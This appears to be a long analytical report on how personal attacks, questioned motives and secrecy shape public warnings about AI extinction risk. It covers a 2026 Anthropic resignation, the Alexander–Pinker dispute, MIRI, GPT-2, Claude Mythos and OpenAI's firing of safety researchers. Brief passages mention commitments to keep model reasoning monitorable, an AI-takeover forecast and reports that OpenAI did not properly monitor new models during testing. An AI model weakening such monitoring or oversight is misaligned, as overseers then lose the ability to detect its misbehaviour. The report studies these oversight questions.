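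A simpler explanation may be that the attacks on competence failed because readers discounted the sentence about sloppiness as gossip. It only reported what other researchers felt, while the sentences about fraud cited an official investigation. A scientist with a documented record of mistakes might have lost as much support as one with a paying client.

The attacks in the experiments also faced less resistance than most real ones. Nobody answered them, and the questionnaire presented each accusation as fact, so readers had no reason to suspect the accuser. Readers also had no political loyalties to defend, whereas the loss of trust in climate scientists after the East Anglia leak depended heavily on people's politics. The experiments therefore show how much an accusation can affect readers' judgment of an unfamiliar claim when it is believed and unanswered, which is probably close to the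 largest effect it can have.

It is also hard to say whether readers overreacted, because nobody rated a claim before hearing that a scientist had made it. In the student experiment, a typical conflict-of-interest attack would have moved the claim that averaged 3.03 to about 3.6, close to the scale's midpoint of 3.5. These readers may have just stopped counting the scientist's word and gone back to having no opinion, which would be reasonable, rather than concluding that the claim was false.

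### Hostile comments from readers

Online, readers often see a warning together with other people's reactions to it. In 2022, German researchers showed 301 people posts by fictional experts about the long-term effects of COVID-19, each with one reader's comment underneath. The comment was neutral, calmly dismissive or angrily dismissive. Overall, the type of comment made no significant difference to how credible people found the post or how trustworthy they found the expert. People's existing opinions about COVID-19 mattered much more.

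The angry comments may even have helped some of the experts. People rated the integrity of experts who cited research findings at 5.8 out of 7 when the comment was angry, compared with 5.4 when it was neutral. Experts who relied on a story about a patient or relative did not get this benefit. These differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had expected angry comments to lower trust overall.

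The comments in this experiment rejected what the expert had said but did not accuse the expert of anything. Gierth and Bromme (2020) studied comments that questioned scientists' motives or the complexity of their research, and found that they did reduce trust. Together with the results on conflicts of interest, this suggests that an accusation reduces trust more than anger does. However, one comment under one post only weakly resembles the hundreds that a prominent scientist may get.

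Insults in comments may instead push readers further apart. Anderson and colleagues asked people to read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, followed by comments that made the same points either politely or with name-calling. On average, the rude comments did not make nanosilver seem more or less risky, but readers' opinions of the risk depended more on whether they had supported nanotechnology beforehand. Polls that report only a national figure could miss this kind of effect.

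### When a motive is a reason for doubt

Logic textbooks often treat the ad hominem attack as a fallacy, because a claim can be true whoever makes it. But people who cannot check a claim have to rely on the speaker's word, so it is sensible for them to ask whether the speaker would say the same thing if the claim were false.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not. The warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to 40 percent. An expert who profits from alarm might give the same warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 80 percent of the time if it is not. In that case, the warning should raise the estimate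 only to about 11 percent.

A listener who discovers the expert's motive therefore has good reason to lower their estimate from 40 percent to about 11, but not below the original 10. The fallacy is to treat a bad motive as evidence that the danger is not real. The motive also doesn't affect the listener's other evidence. If the expert has published data that other people have checked, it hardly matters who paid for the work. Scientists seem to reason this way more than the public does. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which scientists thought the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding.

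Attacks on motives are more relevant to AI than to climate. Richard Muller could test the East Anglia temperature record by doing his own analysis, but nobody can test an estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The estimate is a judgment based on arguments and experience of building AI systems. Most people can't assess either, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who made the estimate.

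A company that warns about its own product may be trying to sell it, discourage competitors or avoid blame later, so we can't infer much from its interests unless we know which motive dominates. A fair critic who doubts a researcher's warning because the researcher owns shares in an AI company will also doubt an investor's reassurance for the same reason.

### An Anthropic researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

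Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon's resignation drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI, by the count in paddo (2026), *I Agree With Jacob*. paddo also noted that Amodei agreed with the warning and then published a plan to keep building.

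The attacks began almost at once. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op" prepared long in advance. Musk was responding to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction spread Coxon's messages within minutes. Thayer traced some of these people's funding to Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is partly funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men are Anthropic investors. Thayer also thought it suspicious that the warning came so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill.

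Critics suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from the panic through regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Expensive safety rules favour rich companies because new competitors can't afford to follow them. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had made a similar charge the previous year in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). He wrote that companies had pushed for heavy regulation of their competitors, including those that release their models openly, and that some entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers to interest investors.

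Other critics concentrated on Coxon himself. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared AI for years before he joined the industry, whereas most reports implied that his work had alarmed him. Goertzel described an organised campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has paid for much of the work on AI risk. He still wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

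Pirate Wires, an online publication, made the most specific accusation. Its post, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, says Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation. Unnamed sources told the publication that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients who warn about AI, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, timed to overlap with the resignation.

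Some of these accusations matter more than others in deciding whether to believe Coxon. His earlier fears make his resignation less informative, because someone who was already convinced could have resigned without seeing anything alarming inside Anthropic. If he lied about the public relations firm, there would be reason to doubt his claims about other things that only he could know. But using such a firm is ordinary, and the evidence that he concealed it comes from anonymous sources. Knowing who shared his messages barely helps in judging whether they were true, since people tend to share what they agree with.

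Coxon's central factual claim was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and others who build it confirmed that they believe this, so listeners did not have to rely on Coxon's word. Attacks on Coxon could not settle the separate question of whether that belief is correct.

The science writer Philip Ball raised this question without alleging a conspiracy. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the AI industry had for years taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else could understand. So when the engineers said their work might end the world, journalists hardly asked how they knew. Ball thinks the industry now believes its own story. This is a better criticism than the charge of conspiracy because it explains how sincere people could be wrong. But Ball also calls Coxon a "junior researcher" and wonders why he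 made such an impression when more senior people, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had been saying much the same.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In October, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, answered the charge of corporate interest. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three motives that critics attribute to AI companies. Some critics think the companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, some think they do it to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, and the largest group suspects regulatory capture. Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false".

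His first argument is that experts with no connection to the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. He adds that Hinton left Google to warn people, that fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio never worked for a major AI company, and that several researchers gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

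Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried about superintelligence before they had companies. Amodei joined a long discussion about its risk in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate. Alexander also thinks the supposed plots would be a very stupid way to make money.

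These arguments count strongly against the idea that companies invented the danger. The product did not exist in 2013, so nobody could have been promoting it then. Giving up shares is also good evidence of sincerity, as was Paul Berg's decision to give up an experiment in the 1970s.

They are weaker against the charge that companies now use a danger they sincerely believe in. A chief executive can fear AI, want rules that would reduce the danger, and prefer the version of those rules that hurts smaller competitors most. To test that charge, we would have to look at which laws the companies support and oppose, since we can't judge it from Amodei's opinions in 2013. The independent experts may also be less independent than they look, because several of the people on Alexander's list knew one another and had read the same essays. Alexander also has a stake in the answer, since he helped write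 *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI kills nearly everyone.

The dispute also shows how people can interpret any evidence to fit an accusation of bad motives. When Amodei agreed with Coxon, people who trusted Amodei took it as honesty, and people who suspected a plot took it as part of the plot. If a critic would have called silence a cover-up and agreement a marketing stunt, neither response could have counted against the accusation.

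### Who promoted the backlash

Tyler Johnston, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), directed the same suspicion at the accusers. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connected AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and each rose sharply just afterwards.

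According to Johnston, much of this came from an overlapping network with ties to the AI industry and the White House. The network included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups linked to the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

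Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so he was investigating his own opponents. He admits that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism. He writes that the charge of running an organised campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

His evidence shows that people connected to the industry were prominent in the backlash, but it is weaker on how much of the backlash they caused. He searched for tweets that made these attacks, so he could not compare them with other kinds of criticism. We would expect attacks to rise suddenly after the resignation whether they came from paid campaigners or from ordinary critics who had just read the news. He also found attackers with no known industry ties, such as the technology commentator Brian Roemmele,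 and a few on the left who think the warnings are advertising for AI companies.

If Johnston is right about all of it, that would be a reason to give less weight to the volume of criticism, just as Thayer's findings, if correct, are a reason to give less weight to how fast Coxon's messages spread. It would not make any of the critics' arguments wrong. For example, any lawyer can examine a lobbyist's claim that liability law is enough to control AI companies.

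The view that conduct is secondary predicts that personal attacks work for the side with more institutional power, and the backlash does fit that prediction. A president and a large venture capital firm can repeat an accusation far more often than its targets can answer it. But the targets had resources too, including rich donors, sympathetic members of Congress and a chief executive who agreed with them, so the two sides were closer in power than climate scientists and the oil industry were in the 1990s.

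### Alexander and Pinker

The exchange between Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker involved two writers who admire each other and share most of their values. Pinker had expressed doubt about AI catastrophes in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from psychology, biology and real AI, and that those involved shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with the effective altruists and the rationalists, a community of people interested in clear thinking. The habit was to pile one dubious assumption on another. This criticizes an argument, and someone could answer it by defending the assumptions, but the remark about membership adds only guilt by association.

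On 20 September 2026, frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. He said Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough. He also accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people feared AI because they were men, that their unconventional lifestyles were a reason not to trust them, and that they "should be laughed out of the room".

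Pinker (2026) declined to debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates are a poor way to find the truth because they reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but repeated that most of the catastrophe scenarios were preposterous. He said that people should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person, and that he had never called Alexander names or even criticised him in public.

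Both descriptions of Pinker's conduct could be accurate. Pinker defended himself against the charge of insulting Alexander, but Alexander was complaining about insults to a group he belongs to, some of which Pinker had only passed on. When someone shares a post calling a group paranoid, its members will feel that he means them, even if he has not named them.

Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), was more aggressive. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted one because challenging Pinker to a duel would be illegal. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading Pinker's words back to him on stage and watching him squirm. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards.

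Alexander's answer to Pinker's arguments was the more useful part. Pinker had objected that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only know what it has learned from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He cited evidence that mental abilities tend to be correlated in people, rats and other animals, and that AI models that improve at one task usually improve at many others.

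Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had disputed Alexander's prediction that larger models would stop failing at simple problems, such as counting three trophies on a table. GPT-4 could do such problems easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

This criticism of Pinker's judgment is in a sense personal, but it is fair. Readers can check his predictions, and his record should affect how far they trust his next one about AI progress. But the criticism doesn't answer everything he said. A system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still need slow experiments to learn how to make a weapon. Alexander's examples show that AI keeps becoming more capable, which is only one step in an argument that it will kill people.

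On 23 November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, taking the heading of his first section, "Really? Really?", from Alexander's fantasy about the debate. He quoted the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. He pointed out that Alexander had put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and that *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. The scenario puts the killing in mid-2030, so a reader could easily mistake the earlier date for a failed prediction of extinction.

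By then Pinker was using ridicule too, though he aimed it at the forecast. He called Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. In this satirical review, written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Hollis Robbins awards points to each man and finds "more evasion than quarrel", since both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. If Robbins is right, two months of argument about honour drew attention away from an agreement that matters more for policy than the exact definition of intelligence.

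The exchange gives some support to both the restraint view and the alarm view. Alexander's attack drew a detailed answer from Pinker, a famous opponent, which years of politer essays by other people had not done. But it also gave Pinker a reason to discuss his own conduct in part of his first letter. Neither man said he had changed his mind about the danger. A private letter might have done no better, because both had defended their positions in public for years and had reputations to protect.

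### Attacks by people who warn of AI risk

Someone else worried about extinction had attacked Pinker before Alexander did. In 2019 Phil Torres, who studied existential risk, published a long criticism of *Enlightenment Now* in *Salon*. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) reports that Torres told readers not to assume that Pinker's scholarship was reliable and to look for errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed". Pointing out mistakes in a book is ordinary criticism that readers can check, but suggesting that the writer hid them on purpose is an accusation of fraud. In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, such accusations were among the most damaging things said about a scientist.

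People who warn about AI also use the argument from financial interest. Alexander's essay rejects it as an explanation for the warnings, but mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, the one pioneer of deep learning who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander draws no conclusion from this, but readers will. If we apply his test for Amodei and ask what LeCun thought before he had the company, we find that LeCun was dismissing the danger years earlier.

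Andrew Critch's memory of advocates being rude to LeCun, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about AI executives and toilet paper, belong to the same pattern. Allies accuse one another too. Some people who favour blunt warnings say that effective altruists treat every statement as strategic and spin their views instead of reporting them. Such charges are hard to test because they concern private thoughts, and they give outside critics material to quote.

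Coxon's resignation messages also criticised people's conduct, but his claim was about conduct. Nobody can argue that a company is reckless, a regulator is dishonest or a laboratory has a poor safety record without discussing their behaviour. An attack becomes a distraction when the speaker uses it to avoid a question that doesn't depend on anyone's character, such as whether larger models will keep improving.

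Nobody has counted each side's attacks, so we cannot say which side behaves worse. The two sides seem to make different accusations. Critics of the warnings tend to accuse the people giving them of being paid, organised or strange, while those people tend to accuse their critics of being reckless or dishonest, or of protecting an investment. Apart from strangeness, nearly all of these accusations are attacks on integrity or goodwill, the kind that did the most damage in the experiments.

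### Did any of this change public opinion?

Many Americans were worried about extinction from AI before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Sixty-three percent thought AI would probably become too advanced for people to control.

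In the following weeks, pollsters found high levels of concern about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the resignation. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) followed on 22 September. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

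The figures of 53, 63 and 73 percent come from different questions, so they do not establish a steady rise. A person can be concerned about something, or think that it could happen, without thinking it likely. The figures are compatible with a large increase in worry or with hardly any.

There is better evidence that people were paying more attention. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that the importance of AI to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. This fits the argument that alarm works by getting people to notice a subject. But the finding doesn't show whether the alarm itself, Coxon's status as an insider or the heavy news coverage caused the rise.

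YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 17. If the backlash had persuaded many people, we might expect concern to have fallen, particularly among conservatives, who were the most likely to hear the attacks from politicians they trust.

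That gap resembles the partisan gap over climate change. Most members of Congress who took up Coxon's warning were Democrats, and his critics worked hard to link AI safety with the left. But the trend covers three years, and much of the gap may have opened before Coxon became known. A comparison between two dates also can't separate the effect of attacks on campaigners from the effect of party leaders' positions, which had the largest effect in the climate studies.

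None of these results shows whether people trusted the speakers less. Researchers could test this with a survey like the one Leiserowitz and colleagues ran after the East Anglia leak. They could ask people whether they had heard that Coxon was part of an organised campaign, then measure their trust in him separately from their belief in the danger. The survey would work best if some respondents had answered the same questions before September.

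The backlash had not produced a majority against regulation by the end of September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, more than were concerned about human survival, so some people who doubted the warning about survival evidently still supported the standards.

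## Secrecy and disclosure in warnings about AI

Pirate Wires accused Jacob Coxon of hiding his work with a public relations firm, and other critics accused AI companies of hiding their motives. Both sides in the AI dispute complain about secrecy, but they use the word for at least four practices, which affect a warning in different ways.

- People withhold dangerous details when they announce a hazard without explaining how to produce it. This can prevent harm, and it suggests that they mean what they say. But listeners must take part of the warning on trust.
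- People deliberate in private when they discuss a danger among themselves before telling the public, or instead of telling it. They can speculate and change their minds without embarrassment, as the Asilomar organisers hoped when they kept their agenda narrow. Those left out may later suspect a cover-up.
- People hide evidence when they keep back data or methods that others need to check a claim. This gains them little except time. Once an audience finds out, it can reasonably assume that the evidence was unfavourable, as many readers of the 2009 climate emails did.
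- Employers silence insiders with contracts, threats or dismissals. They may be protecting real trade secrets, and they may succeed in keeping a warning quiet. But if the public learns of it, the employer's reassurances become harder to believe.

A company that keeps a model private because it is dangerous also withholds the best evidence of the danger.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they get hot enough. The reaction would spread around the world if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it. Nobody could test this safely, so the physicists calculated both rates and found that the gas would lose energy faster. They exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

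The public heard about the question years later. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. Compton had said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that, with 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

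Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Compton did not dispute Buck's account in the three years before he died, so he probably did set a limit. But he and Bethe evidently disagreed about how certain the answer was, and nobody outside the project could have known that in 1945.

The physics was correct despite the secrecy, as later explosions confirmed. But secrecy did not settle the matter inside the government. One of the scientists complained that the question had ended up in a document sent to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and asking about it. The officials could not follow the calculation and had no independent physicist to ask.

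In a later case, publication let an outsider challenge the reasoning in a risk assessment, which no outsider had been able to do for the bomb. In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, might destroy the earth. The laboratory's director had physicists write a public assessment, and a second group published another through CERN, the European physics laboratory. The second group put the chance of one kind of disaster at no more than two in a hundred million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". After reading their assessment, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that even this could mean 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The figure was an upper limit, so the real danger may have been far smaller.

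### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI chose secrecy for a different reason. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its discoveries inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written largely by Nate Soares, explains that ideas for making AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI.

Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic puts guaranteed limits on a computer's rounding errors but cannot be used to make the computer faster, so he thought MIRI should publish ideas of that kind widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it led to programs that can, so publishing ideas like it might speed up the danger.

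Another of his reasons was that researchers had been shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He also said that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and that few outsiders found them useful.

Soares also thought machine-learning researchers had begun to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it could describe it without talking nonsense, which good scientists can "smell". If so, it makes sense to wait until an idea is clear before promoting it. But it often takes a sceptical outsider to tell people that they are talking nonsense, and MIRI acknowledged that it would get less of this criticism. It also expected more trouble recruiting researchers and persuading donors, who would see less of what they were paying for.

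Outsiders could verify little of the new research. Some funders trusted MIRI anyway, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy granted it $7.7 million over two years. That December, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's Malo Bourgon wrote that the research had largely failed. Nobody outside could have discovered this, so the admission is some evidence of MIRI's honesty. It does not show whether critics would have found the problem sooner if they had seen the work.

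MIRI's secrecy policy covered its research but not its warning, which anyone could still read, so the policy probably affected the warning's acceptance indirectly. Experts in adjacent fields who wanted technical work to examine got less of it, and Muehlhauser thinks a lack of such work held back molecular nanotechnology. In 2018 MIRI said it was not trying to influence the wider field at all, but by 2024 public persuasion had become its main work.

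### GPT-2

In February 2019, three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI withheld a working product, the full version of GPT-2, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI published a paper, some samples and a version less than a tenth the size of the full one, and planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

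Journalists reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers laughed at the idea. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Others pointed out that the model used known methods on a larger scale, and suspected a publicity stunt.

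These critics could test the small model, but for the full one they had only OpenAI's samples and test scores. OpenAI had therefore asked them to accept a claim about danger while withholding the model they would normally examine. The company had "open" in its name, and Merton's norm that findings belong to everyone was particularly strong in machine learning, where researchers often published their code.

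In August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. We usually can't tell whether a restriction prevented a harm or the harm would never have happened anyway, but here anyone could have misused the students' copy for more than two months, so the critics were apparently right about this model.

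OpenAI had also presented the release as a rehearsal for more powerful systems, and that argument has held up better. Researchers now take it for granted that a developer might hold back a model. But OpenAI rehearsed in public with a model that turned out to be fairly harmless, which gave people who doubted later warnings an example to cite.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth.

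Unlike the secrecy in the GPT-2 decision, this secrecy protected the company's reputation whether or not the information was dangerous. It was also hidden from outsiders, who could not know that former employees had a reason to say nothing until somebody spoke out.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some of which Altman had signed. Outsiders could therefore check the agreements, but not what Altman had read before he signed. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

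Agreements like these also hurt a careful company, because its employees' silence no longer does much to reassure outsiders. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless about safety. If employees can speak freely, the chance that nobody complains in a given year might be 80 percent if the company is careful and 20 percent if it is careless. A year without complaints should then lower the person's estimate of the chance that the company is careless from 50 percent to 20 percent. If employees would lose their shares by complaining, the chances of a year without complaints might be 95 percent and 90 percent, and the estimate should fall only to about 49 percent.

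The discovery probably helped the warning. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with the public when no adequate internal process existed. Six signed anonymously. They mentioned human extinction, but they demanded protection for speaking out, which people who doubted the danger could also support. In 2025 California passed a law that protects AI company employees who report catastrophic risks.

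### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a more specific danger than OpenAI had with GPT-2. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers got similar tools.

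Withholding details is normal in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after the maker has fixed it. The maker can check the claim immediately, and others can check it after publication. The researcher can also prove when they found the flaw by publishing a hash of a document describing it. A hash is a short code calculated from the document, and it doesn't reveal what the document says. Once the researcher releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches.

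Only the selected organisations could test Mythos themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Outsiders could therefore confirm part of Anthropic's warning without access to the model.

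Joining the programme was stronger evidence that an organisation accepted the warning than a survey answer would have been. But members also got early use of a powerful tool, so they had a reason to join even if they thought Anthropic was exaggerating. On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A sceptic could see the quick release as a sign that the danger had been overstated. Anthropic could answer that it had needed the time to build safeguards, and outsiders could not easily tell which was true.

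### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dropped its exit agreements, but in autumn 2026 it faced a new accusation of silencing insiders. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

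OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and later called this a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reason to worry about security that month, when police arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

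The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company, wrote that they had stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's policies on outside investigators while the company was still writing them. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR.
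- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, which means that people can still read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He said that senior staff had supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

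The dismissed employees also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's latest model to *The Information*, and said it had damaged their own work. Their main complaint was that the sudden dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied punishing anyone for doing so or abandoning its safety commitment.

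Both sides' accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a rule in good faith when the rule is new or vague, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need the rules as they stood in September, the messages, and some idea of whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in others.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this along with a letter from members of Congress. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. But the messages may no longer exist, in which case neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

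The dismissals drew more attention to the researchers' concerns. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information, and sent him 11 sets of questions. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had reportedly answered that testing had to move fast. The Democrats complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If they are right, the omission was more serious secrecy than anything the researchers were accused of, because it kept evidence from people trying to check the company's account.

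On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The agreements met part of the researchers' request, but Altman had already promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so the researchers' letter may have made no difference. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

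One of the assessors, Apollo Research, published its terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how a deletion weakens its conclusions, so readers will have some idea of how much they are missing.

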